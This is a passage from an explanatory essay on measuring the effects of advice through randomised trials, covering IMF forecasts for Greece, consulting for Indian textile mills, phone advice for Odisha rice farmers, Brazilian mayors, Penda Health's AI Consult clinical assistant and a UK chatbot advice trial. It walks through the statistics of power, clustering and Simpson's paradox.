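| Staff assumed too small a multiplier | Supported: they later doubled it |
| This made the growth forecast too optimistic | Partly supported: stalled reforms and political turmoil also reduced growth |
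| The forecast convinced staff that the debt was safe | Largely contradicted: they said they could not vouch for it |
| Greece therefore kept its full debt in 2010 | Contradicted as the main reason: euro area governments had ruled out a reduction |
| The delay deepened the slump | Considered likely by the reviewers, but records alone cannot establish it |

The growth forecast may still have mattered in another way, because even under the new exception the Fund's main projection had to show that the debt was sustainable. A gloomier forecast might have made the loan impossible to approve. But the records show that the Fund's staff saw the risk, and that the Board accepted it largely because it feared that the crisis would spread. Whether that choice was worth the harm to Greece depends partly on how much the delay worsened the slump, if at all, which is a question about a treatment effect.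 Documents from 2010 cannot settle it because they cannot show how the Greek economy would have fared if the Board had chosen differently.

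## Human advice tested by randomisation: Indian mills, Odisha's farmers and Brazilian mayors

The IMF advises each country separately and does not assign its recommendations by lottery, but an adviser with many clients can. Economists have used lotteries to decide who received advice, or an invitation to hear it, in trials of management consulting in Indian textile mills, recorded phone messages for rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha, and a briefing for Brazilian mayors.

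### Consultants in seventeen textile firms

An international consulting firm telephoned 66 textile firms near Mumbai, each with 100 to 1,000 employees, and offered them free advice. Seventeen firms, with a total of 28 plants, agreed to commit their senior managers' time. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) found no significant differences in observable characteristics between these firms and the other 49.

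In every plant, the consultants spent about 15 days measuring performance and writing recommendations. In the 11 firms chosen by lottery, they then worked about 15 days a month for four more months to help managers carry out the recommendations. They concentrated on 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Managers learned, for example, to service machines regularly, record the causes of breakdowns, keep the floor tidy, and sort defects by type and review them every day. Before the project, 19 percent of the factory workforce only checked and mended cloth.

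According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, productivity in the treated plants rose by 16.6 percent within the first year. From the changes in the plants, the researchers estimated that yearly profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. Their 2011 working paper had estimated an 11 percent rise in productivity and a $230,000 rise in profit, so it is more certain that the plants gained than how much they gained.

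The control plants also received the diagnosis and the recommendations, so the trial measures the effect of adding months of help. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of business support, reports that firms with only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. A report from an expensive consulting firm evidently changed much less than having its staff work on the factory floor.

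### How seventeen firms can be enough

There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 firms out of 17. If the extra help made no difference to any firm, each would have had the same results in either group, so an evaluator could calculate the gap between the two groups that each draw would have produced. If only 60 of those gaps were as large as the real one, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 draws. Bloom and colleagues used this method, called a permutation test, because it stays valid however few firms there are. It can still be too weak to be useful. With four shops there are only six possible draws, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance at least one time in six.

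The researchers also had about 100 weeks of data for each plant, which helps up to a point. Suppose a plant's output varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and lasting differences between plants have a standard deviation of 10 percent.

- Uncertainty from one week's data: √(20² + 10²) = 22 percent
- Uncertainty from the average of 100 weeks: √(20² ÷ 100 + 10²) = 10 percent

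Another thousand weeks of data would barely reduce the second figure. Comparing each plant with its own earlier record removes differences that existed before the study, but not the effect of a large order that one firm happens to win during it. Only adding more firms would help with that.

Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. Defects and machine stoppages fell in the treated plants, as expected if the new practices were working, and the owners introduced the practices in their other plants without being paid to. None of this shows that the result would hold for the 49 firms that did not take part. Most of those that gave a reason said they did not need help or could not spare their managers, and some may have been right.

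### What the mills kept

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the mills about eight years after the main consulting had ended. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but they still used clearly more of the practices than the control plants did. The practices had spread widely to other plants of the same firms, but few had spread between firms.

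According to Innovation Growth Lab, the plants with full support had cut their workforce by a quarter, and looms per worker had risen by 26.7 percent. Looms per worker is a cruder measure than the first-year one because it leaves out how much good cloth the looms produced. These firms had also become more likely to hire consultants and had improved their marketing, which the programme never covered. The lasting difference may therefore be partly due to later advice as well as to the practices that survived.

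### Phone messages for rice farmers

Sending a consultant for 75 days to a farmer with less than a hectare of rice would be far too expensive. Odisha has about 4,900 government farm advisers for more than eight million farmers, and most farmers never deal with one. In 2018 a free phone service called Ama Krushi began sending farmers a recorded message each week. Precision Development, a non-profit, built the service with the state government and ran it for the first few years. The advice depends on the farmer's location, type of land and sowing method, and on the weather. If the monsoon is late, for example, the message is to wait before sowing. Farmers can also record questions, though only 4 percent did so in the trial's first season.

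Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, recruited 13,675 rice farmers who had a mobile phone and wanted such a service. A lottery gave half of them access. The follow-up surveys covered only the 5,204 who joined first, and about 80 percent of them answered each round. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development and a third is an unpaid member of its board, but they registered their analysis plan before the first follow-up survey.

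The table shows the effects of the offer. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, most of them calculated from the published standard errors or p-values.

| Step | Season | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of recommended practices | 2021 | +0.11 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.20) |
| Use of core practices | 2021 | +0.07 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.12) |
| Rice per hectare | 2021 and 2022 | +1.7% (−0.3 to +3.8) |
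| Total rice harvest | 2021 and 2022 | +4.1% (1.0 to 7.3) |
| Farmers who lost over half their crop | 2022 | −2.0 points, from 20.8% (−4.1 to +0.1) |
| Profit from rice | 2021 | +4.2% (−19 to +28) |

Take-up was high by a loose definition of use. In the first season, 94 percent of the farmers with access listened to at least one piece of farming advice for more than ten seconds. If that counts as use, the effect of using the service must be almost the same as the effect of being offered it. The average farmer picked up 55 percent of the calls, heard most of the message in 24 percent of them, and spent 28 minutes on the service that season. A typical farmer's knowledge rose from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Individual practices, such as applying zinc or replacing old seed, became a few percentage points more common.

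The harvest grew by a larger percentage than the yield per hectare because farmers with access also reported planting about 1.8 percent more land. The extra land accounts for roughly half of the increase in the harvest but could be due to chance, so the 1.7 percent gain in yield is a safer measure of how much their farming improved. Higher costs also offset part of the gain. In the smaller group of 1,929 farmers who gave details of their costs and sales, the harvest was worth 1,456 rupees more and production costs were 820 rupees higher, although both estimates are imprecise.

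The estimated effects also varied widely between places. Where very heavy rain had submerged fields in 2021, farmers with access to the service harvested 9.4 percent more than the control group. Where rain was scarce in 2022, the share who lost over half their crop was 5.8 percentage points lower among those with access. Where a river flooded that August, the service made no detectable difference, and it is hard to see how phone messages could have helped. These patterns are plausible, but Cole and colleagues identified the weather events afterwards and tested many combinations. After they adjusted for the number of tests, the two gains were only weakly significant, and chance could explain the differences between affected and unaffected areas.

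### Checking the farmers against satellites

A farmer who has had free advice for a year may report a better harvest out of politeness. The researchers therefore walked round each farmer's main rice plot with a GPS device, cut and weighed rice on sample plots, and trained a model to predict yield from satellite images. This gave them an estimate for almost everyone in the trial, including farmers who had not answered the surveys. Predicted yields were similar for farmers who answered and those who did not, so drop-out probably did not distort the survey results much.

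The satellite data gave less support to the effect itself. The next table compares three measures of the effect on main-plot yield among farmers who answered the surveys.

| Measure of yield | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harvest ÷ reported area | +3.5% | +1.9% |
| Reported harvest ÷ area measured before the trial | +2.4% | −0.2% |
| Satellite prediction | +0.9% | −0.3% |

Only the satellite estimate for 2021 is distinguishable from zero, and it confirms a small improvement. It probably understates the gain, because the model predicts too little variation between good and bad plots. The model was also trained on few failed crops, so it could easily miss the benefit of a service that mainly prevents failures. To explain the 2022 result, Cole and colleagues suggest that farmers had planted a different part of the plot from the one measured in 2021. The middle row fits this explanation,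 since the gain disappears there even though it uses the farmers' own harvest figures. But this also means that the 2022 gain on these plots depends on how much land farmers said they had planted, so it remains in doubt.

### Telling mayors about research

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each with an elected mayor who has considerable power over local policy, so a trial can have governments as its participants. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which holds a convention for incoming mayors every four years. In late 2016 they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen by lottery, to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor described randomised trials of letters reminding people to pay their taxes, gave the main estimate of their effect as 12 percent, and showed the mayors a sample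 letter.

About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached someone in 81 percent of them. In the control group, estimates of the letters' effect were on average 7.0 points away from the 12 percent figure. Attendance reduced that distance by 1.4 points, or a fifth. The shift was about as large among tax officials as among mayors, so the mayors seem to have passed the information on.

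Attendance also raised the share of municipalities that used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7 percent. The confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The effect of the offer is much smaller, 0.379 × 10.3 = 3.9 points, because most invited mayors stayed away. (The researchers later emailed the absent mayors a link to a summary, which would make 10.3 slightly too high if any acted on it, but few opened it.)

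A mayor who wanted to please the researchers might falsely claim to have adopted the policy, but the tax officials had less reason to do so, and their answers gave almost the same estimate. The session did not affect municipalities' use of financial rewards for paying taxes, so it had not simply made them keener to collect. It is less clear that the research findings persuaded the mayors. They may have acted because they had now heard of the letters, or because a session backed by Harvard and Columbia seemed to recommend them.

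In a separate experiment with 764 local officials, Hjort and colleagues found that the officials changed their beliefs more after seeing results from large studies than from small ones. They gave no more weight to studies from Colombia and Jamaica than to studies from the United States. About a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

Adoption is a process measure, and the researchers could not observe whether more people paid their taxes. A rough calculation shows that the extra revenue would have been far too small to see in budget data. Local taxes provide about 6 percent of these municipalities' revenue. If the letters increase local tax receipts by 12 percent, a municipality that adopts the policy gains 0.12 × 6 = 0.7 percent of its revenue. Averaged over all the invited municipalities, the gain is 0.039 × 0.7 = 0.03 percent.

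Even that figure depends on the letters working as well in Brazil as in the trials elsewhere, and on officials writing them properly. Residents also pay the extra money, so they are better off only if the municipality spends it on something they value more, or if collecting it makes the tax burden fairer. And the mayors who came gave up something that may also have been useful, such as a session on budgeting or time with other mayors.

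### Where the effects shrank

In Brazil, the advice lost most of its potential effect before the session began, because 62 percent of the invited mayors never heard it. In Odisha, nearly all the farmers heard some advice, but it changed few of their habits. Hearing about a recommended seed does not help a farmer who already uses it or cannot afford it.

The effect was much larger in the mills partly because the consultants did much more, and partly because the firms that would not cooperate had dropped out before the lottery. If the consulting raised productivity by 16.6 percent in the 17 willing firms and would have done nothing for the other 49, the average gain from offering it to all 66 would be 16.6 × 17 ÷ 66 = 4.3 percent, close to the percentage gain in Odisha's harvest.

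### Worth having and hard to prove

Ama Krushi cost $972,000 in 2021 and reached 1.37 million farmers, or about $0.71 each. The cost per farmer was $0.37 when the state took over and about $0.19 in 2023, going by that year's figures, because sending recorded messages to five million people costs little more than sending them to one million. The estimated gain in profit was 326 rupees ($4.42) per farmer, more than six times the cost in 2021. The mill consulting had a lower return in its first year. Bloom and colleagues thought a firm would have had to pay about $250,000 for it. If that price covered only one plant, a gain of $325,000 comes to $1.30 per dollar spent.

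Yet the trial in Odisha could not show that farmers' profits rose at all. The confidence interval runs from a loss of $20 per farmer to a gain of $29. Rice profits vary enormously between farmers, and with 1,929 of them the standard error was about $12.56. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample:

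Farmers needed = 1,929 × (2.8 × 12.56 ÷ effect)²

| True gain in profit per farmer | Farmers needed |
|---|---|
| $30.00 | about 2,700 |
| $4.42 (the estimate) | about 122,000 |
| $0.71 (just enough to cover the cost in 2021) | about 4.7 million |

The last trial would need more farmers than the service had when the state took it over. When advice costs less, a smaller benefit is enough to justify it, but detecting a smaller benefit takes a larger trial.

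As with deworming, the service is so cheap that a government can reasonably pay for it on doubtful evidence. If it either adds $4.42 or does nothing, it needed at least a one-in-six chance of working to be worth its 2021 cost, and a one-in-24 chance at the 2023 cost. This reasoning fails if the advice might do harm, and the profit data cannot rule out a small average loss, which would be as hard to detect as a small gain. The main reassurance comes from outcomes that precede profit, since farmers with access to the service harvested more and fewer of them lost most of their crop.

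Cole and colleagues seek a firmer answer by counting only the benefit in areas hit by very heavy rain, where the estimated gain was about $30. They assume that 6 percent of farmers face such rain in an average year and put the long-run return at about $10 per dollar, with an interval of 3.3 to 17.5 for their preferred measure of costs. That interval is too narrow because it relies on profits from a single season and doesn't account for the researchers choosing these areas after seeing that the effect was larger there.

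Pooling trials is another way to get a larger sample. A review that Cole and colleagues cite combined seven digital farming programmes in Asia and Africa and found that yields rose by 4 percent on average. This strengthens the evidence that such advice helps farmers grow more, but a farmer who spends more on fertiliser to get the extra rice may be no better off.

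## An AI assistant for Kenyan clinicians: better decisions, no detected change in patients

AI advice can be as cheap as the phone messages in Odisha, and its benefits can be as hard to prove. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult. Its language model costs about four cents per patient. Two studies in 2025 tested almost the same version of the assistant in the same clinics. The first found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. The second followed patients for 14 days and found no clear difference in how they fared with or without it.

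Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no doctor to consult. As the officer fills in the patient's record, software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore, and a red alert is one the officer must open before continuing. The officer makes every decision. Unlike people who consult a chatbot themselves, the patients never see the advice.

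### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. After a month of settling in, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18).

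The published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it, so the tool prevented about one error in every 14 visits.

The gains depended on getting clinicians to act on the alerts. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits. The rate was similar in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 percent lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40 percent in the comparison group.

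The physicians who rated the care saw only the written record, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement, 32 percent, was in history-taking, where a rater cannot tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. Two OpenAI models that rated the records found 19 and 22 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool, a bigger effect than the physicians had found. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, as a possible reason. Clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes in response to a language model, so another language model might well rate those notes highly.

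The physicians also often disagreed with one another about whether a visit contained a treatment error. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. With errors in about half of visits, two physicians agreed roughly 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This disagreement does not favour either group, because the physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, but it does mean that many of the "errors" were matters of opinion.

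Eight days after each visit, Penda telephoned patients to ask whether they felt better. Only 39 percent answered. Of those, 3.8 percent in the group with the tool and 4.3 percent in the other group did not feel better, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet more than 95 percent of the patients reached felt better within eight days. Most of the errors therefore either did no harm or did harm that takes longer to appear.

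Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to quality. Of those who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9 percent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere for a drug that Penda had rightly refused them.

### More failures, but a lower odds ratio

OpenAI funded the first study and helped to analyse it. The Gates Foundation funded the second, a randomised trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, 52 of whom had the tool. Interviewers who did not know which clinicians had it telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days and reached about 99 percent of them. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for unresolved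 symptoms, the need for unplanned hospital care, missed diagnoses and death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each reported case.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The odds of failure are failures divided by non-failures, so the unadjusted odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08, which means the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool.

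The two figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The clinic in Zimmerman supplied 23 percent of the patients in the group with the tool but 9 percent of those in the group without it. In Pipeline, the proportions were 2 and 13 percent. The next table combines the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented failure rates.

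| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with it | Failure rate without (invented) | Failure rate with (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 | 1.0% | 0.75% |
| Both | 986 | 1,178 | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In this example the tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues dealt with it by fitting a model of this form, where p is a patient's probability of failure:

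log( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = α + β × tool + clinic term + clinician term

The adjusted odds ratio is e^β. The clinic term gives each clinic its own underlying failure rate, so the estimate comes mostly from comparisons within clinics. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, and the clinician term accounts for this. Each clinician had the tool for the whole trial or not at all, so the estimate includes no comparisons of the same clinician with and without it.

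Adjusting is sensible here, as it was in the contract teacher trial, where the Kenyan ministry's schools started ahead. But the estimate changed direction after adjustment, which is a reason for caution, and the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is reasonable because a single visit can change only so much, but the interval also includes a reduction in the odds of almost half.

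The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it appears, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the fall in the adjusted odds of failure, but the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

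### Better notes and partly followed advice

Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 of the trial's records, again without knowing who had the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. If half of the treatment plans met a given standard without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 63 percent met it with the tool.

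The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 percent, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, and the panel thought their response justified in only 28 percent. Penda had coached clinicians heavily in the earlier study, but the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it measured the effect of offering the tool under ordinary conditions. Patients might have gained more if clinicians had followed more of the good advice.

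Specific decisions changed less than the ratings. Among patients with a high fever, 76 percent received antibiotics with the tool and 79 percent without it. There was also no clear difference in the use of malaria drugs or the care of malnourished children, though these comparisons included too few patients to be very informative. The comparison for high blood pressure was larger, with about 5,600 adults. Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7 percent of adults with the tool and 5.5 percent without it. The interval for the odds ratio (0.67 to 1.08) makes a large increase in diagnoses unlikely. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect better notes rather than different care.

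Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (interval 4 to 25 cents), from an average of $3.85. This is more than the four cents the model cost, although that figure leaves out building and maintaining the software. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The researchers decided to analyse spending only after the trial, and they compared several types of medicine, so another study needs to confirm the saving.

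### How many patients would be enough

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. The trial lacked precision mainly because they planned for such a large effect. They attribute the imprecision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the tool was exactly the 2 percent in their plan.

The first study, which ended only four days before the trial began, suggests a smaller effect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13 percent of these errors, failures would fall by 13 percent, from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent. The true effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, or smaller if many failures have nothing to do with the clinician.

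Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for the number of patients needed. For failure rates p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it:

Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.7 percent:

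7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0167) ÷ 0.003² ≈ 31,600 patients per group

This assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others. In the trial, chance assigned clinicians to the tool, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The correction is to multiply the sample by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of patients per clinician and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in results that lies between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of 0.5 ÷ 89 = 0.0056. With this correction, the trial would need 47,400 patients per group, or about 95,000 in total. The table shows how quickly the required number of patients grows as the effect shrinks.

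| Fall in the failure rate | Patients per group before clustering | Total with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.7% | 31,600 | 95,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.9% | 300,000 | 900,000 |

The second row matches the trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000. If that estimate is correct, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

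Agweyu and colleagues say that a larger trial of rarer outcomes, such as hospitalisation and death, might need more than 100,000 patients. The formula gives a similar figure of about 109,000 patients in total to detect a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 percent, even before the correction for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

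Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it could see 95,000 patients in three months. But it has only about 100 clinicians, and more patients per clinician cannot make up for too few clinicians, just as more weeks of data could not make up for too few textile firms. According to *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011), the number of clinicians in each group must exceed ρ times the number of patients needed per group before accounting for clustering. For this trial, the minimum is 31,600 × 0.0056, or about 180 clinicians per group. Penda could supply only about 50 per group, so no number of patients would be enough. At 90 patients each, the trial would need more than 1,000 clinicians in total, so other health organisations would have to take part.

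### Will better decisions reach patients?

There is good reason to think the trial missed a real benefit. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Better decisions cannot do much for these patients within two weeks.

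The trial's main outcome could also miss some of the tool's most valuable effects. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have sent him home without the alert. If his cold had cleared up and nobody had found the defect within 14 days, the trial would probably have counted his treatment as a success. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis and, after an alert, added iron deficiency anaemia. These are selected success stories, but they show how a better diagnosis could improve a patient's health months later.

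The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Clinicians in the first study had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent. Unless the trial kept the same groups, many of its control clinicians had been using AI Consult until that week and may have remembered what they had learned. They also worked alongside colleagues who still had it. Both effects would make the tool look less useful than it is.

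The other possibility is that better ratings do not lead to better health. Clinicians may have written fuller notes but prescribed much the same treatment, as the results for blood pressure suggest. They may also have corrected mainly harmless errors. Research on hospitals is inconclusive. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* reviews studies that checked whether hospitals with better care had fewer deaths. Of two that used the same approach, one found fewer deaths and the other did not. Because of the surrogate paradox, better ratings could in principle even accompany worse health.

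There is strong evidence that AI Consult improves clinicians' records and fairly good evidence that it improves their decisions. A small benefit to patients is plausible, but a health ministry should not count the 29,000 treatment errors that Korom and colleagues expect the tool to prevent each year at Penda as 29,000 patients helped. Following patients with anaemia or high blood pressure for a year would be a better test than checking whether colds have cleared up after 14 days. Patients with these conditions need the right diagnosis to get better, and their blood test results and blood pressure readings do not depend on how well the clinician writes notes.

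### Why rare harms stay hidden

The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. In the main comparison, 14 patients died or were hospitalised when their clinicians had the tool, and 17 when their clinicians didn't have it. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might prevent most such events or nearly double them.

A risk of harm can exist even when a trial finds no cases. If a harm affects each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls this the rule of three. With 4,693 patients, the upper limit on the risk is 3 ÷ 4,693, or about one in 1,560. At 400,000 visits a year, a risk that high would seriously harm about 256 patients annually. A harm that affected one patient in 10,000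 would affect 40 a year at Penda, but the trial had only a 37 percent chance of including at least one case.

Reviewers could also fail to recognise a harm the tool had caused. Bad advice leaves a written trace, but when a green tick stops a clinician from thinking again, the result looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The trial's safety panel reviewed only red alerts. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in 34 percent of the visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green.

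An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, sometimes gave potentially harmful advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 percent), and clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of them. The tool had reduced or removed a risk in 118 other cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice. Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 outputs and found none unsafe. If 7.8 percent of outputs were unsafe, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than one in 1,000, so the two reviews probably applied different standards.

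Finding rare harms therefore requires monitoring long after a trial ends. During the first study, Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, including one for a death in each group. The software had raised red alerts for both patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the alerts because the patient was in the comparison group. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The alerts recommended giving oxygen, but the display was still unreliable, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

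## Who follows AI advice and what follows from it: trials in Britain, Kenya and China

AI Consult gave its advice to Penda's clinicians, and their patients never saw it. Three other randomised trials gave AI advice directly to the people who would have to act on it: British adults with a personal problem, Kenyans running small businesses, and outpatients at a Chinese hospital. The researchers then tracked the British adults' well-being, the business owners' profits and the outpatients' prescriptions.

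### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the British trial in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 adults each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 250. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The ninth, a control group, talked about their hobbies. About 95 percent of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

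By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but they seemed no better off than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, symptoms and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group, after adjusting for starting scores. At the second survey they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the trial rules out all but a very small advantage from discussing a problem.

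The control group also helps in judging harm. In every group, about 6 to 8 percent of people moved above a screening threshold for depression or anxiety. Without a control group, a critic could have blamed the chatbot for all these cases. But with only about 240 people left in the control group, the trial could easily have missed a rise from 7 to 9 percent. A second model also checked each reply and replaced any that looked harmful, so the trial tested a safer chatbot than the one the public used. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

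### Followers felt better in both groups

An evaluator without the control group could have reported a success, because among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice reported more benefit from it than those who did not, and their well-being also improved more. The table shows these differences with 95 percent intervals.

| Followers minus non-followers | Discussed a problem | Discussed a hobby |
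|---|---|---|
| Whether the advice made them feel better (five-point scale) | +1.00 (0.91 to 1.08) | +0.98 (0.76 to 1.19) |
| Change in well-being score after two to three weeks | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

The chatbot also gave tips to the control group, 59.5 percent of whom said they had followed one. These followers were also about one point ahead of the non-followers, although the tips were about hobbies and not the problems in their lives.

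Part of the one-point gap may come from the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", because someone who followed no advice can hardly give a high answer. The well-being score does not have this flaw, but selection bias alone could produce a gap of the size in the table. Suppose half of 100 people are ready to make changes in their lives. Their well-being would rise by 0.2 with or without advice, and 90 percent of them follow whatever advice they get. The other half's well-being would not change, and 50 percent of them follow the advice.

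- Followers: 45 motivated people and 25 others, with an average gain of 45 × 0.2 ÷ 70 = 0.13
- Non-followers: 5 motivated people and 25 others, with an average gain of 5 × 0.2 ÷ 30 = 0.03

Followers come out 0.10 ahead, even though the advice did nothing for anyone.

Luettgau and colleagues offer this explanation and two others. Acting on almost any sensible suggestion might do people good, whatever the subject. Or some people, thinking the researchers hope to hear it, may say both that they followed the advice and that they feel better. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because it randomly assigned what people talked about but not who acted on the advice.

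Comparing followers in the advice groups with followers in the control group would not solve the problem, because they are different kinds of people. Three quarters of people followed advice about a problem, while three fifths followed the advice about a hobby that the control group received. The formula for the effect of use does not help either, since the control group also received and followed advice.

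### What the hobby group can test

Talking about hobbies is a good control for some purposes. Earlier studies had found that people often feel better just after a conversation with an AI system. If the control group had talked to nobody, a gain in the advice groups might have come from the advice or from 20 minutes of friendly attention. Because the control group also got that attention, the trial isolates the effect of discussing a problem rather than hobbies.

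But without a chatbot's advice, people with a problem might ask a friend, search the web or do nothing. They would seldom tell the chatbot about their hobbies instead. The trial had no group without a conversation, so it cannot show whether either kind of chat is better than none. The paper's abstract says that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but the discussion section describes the same gap as a short-lived lift from talking about hobbies. Either description fits the early result, because the trial shows only that people felt better after talking about hobbies than after getting personal advice.

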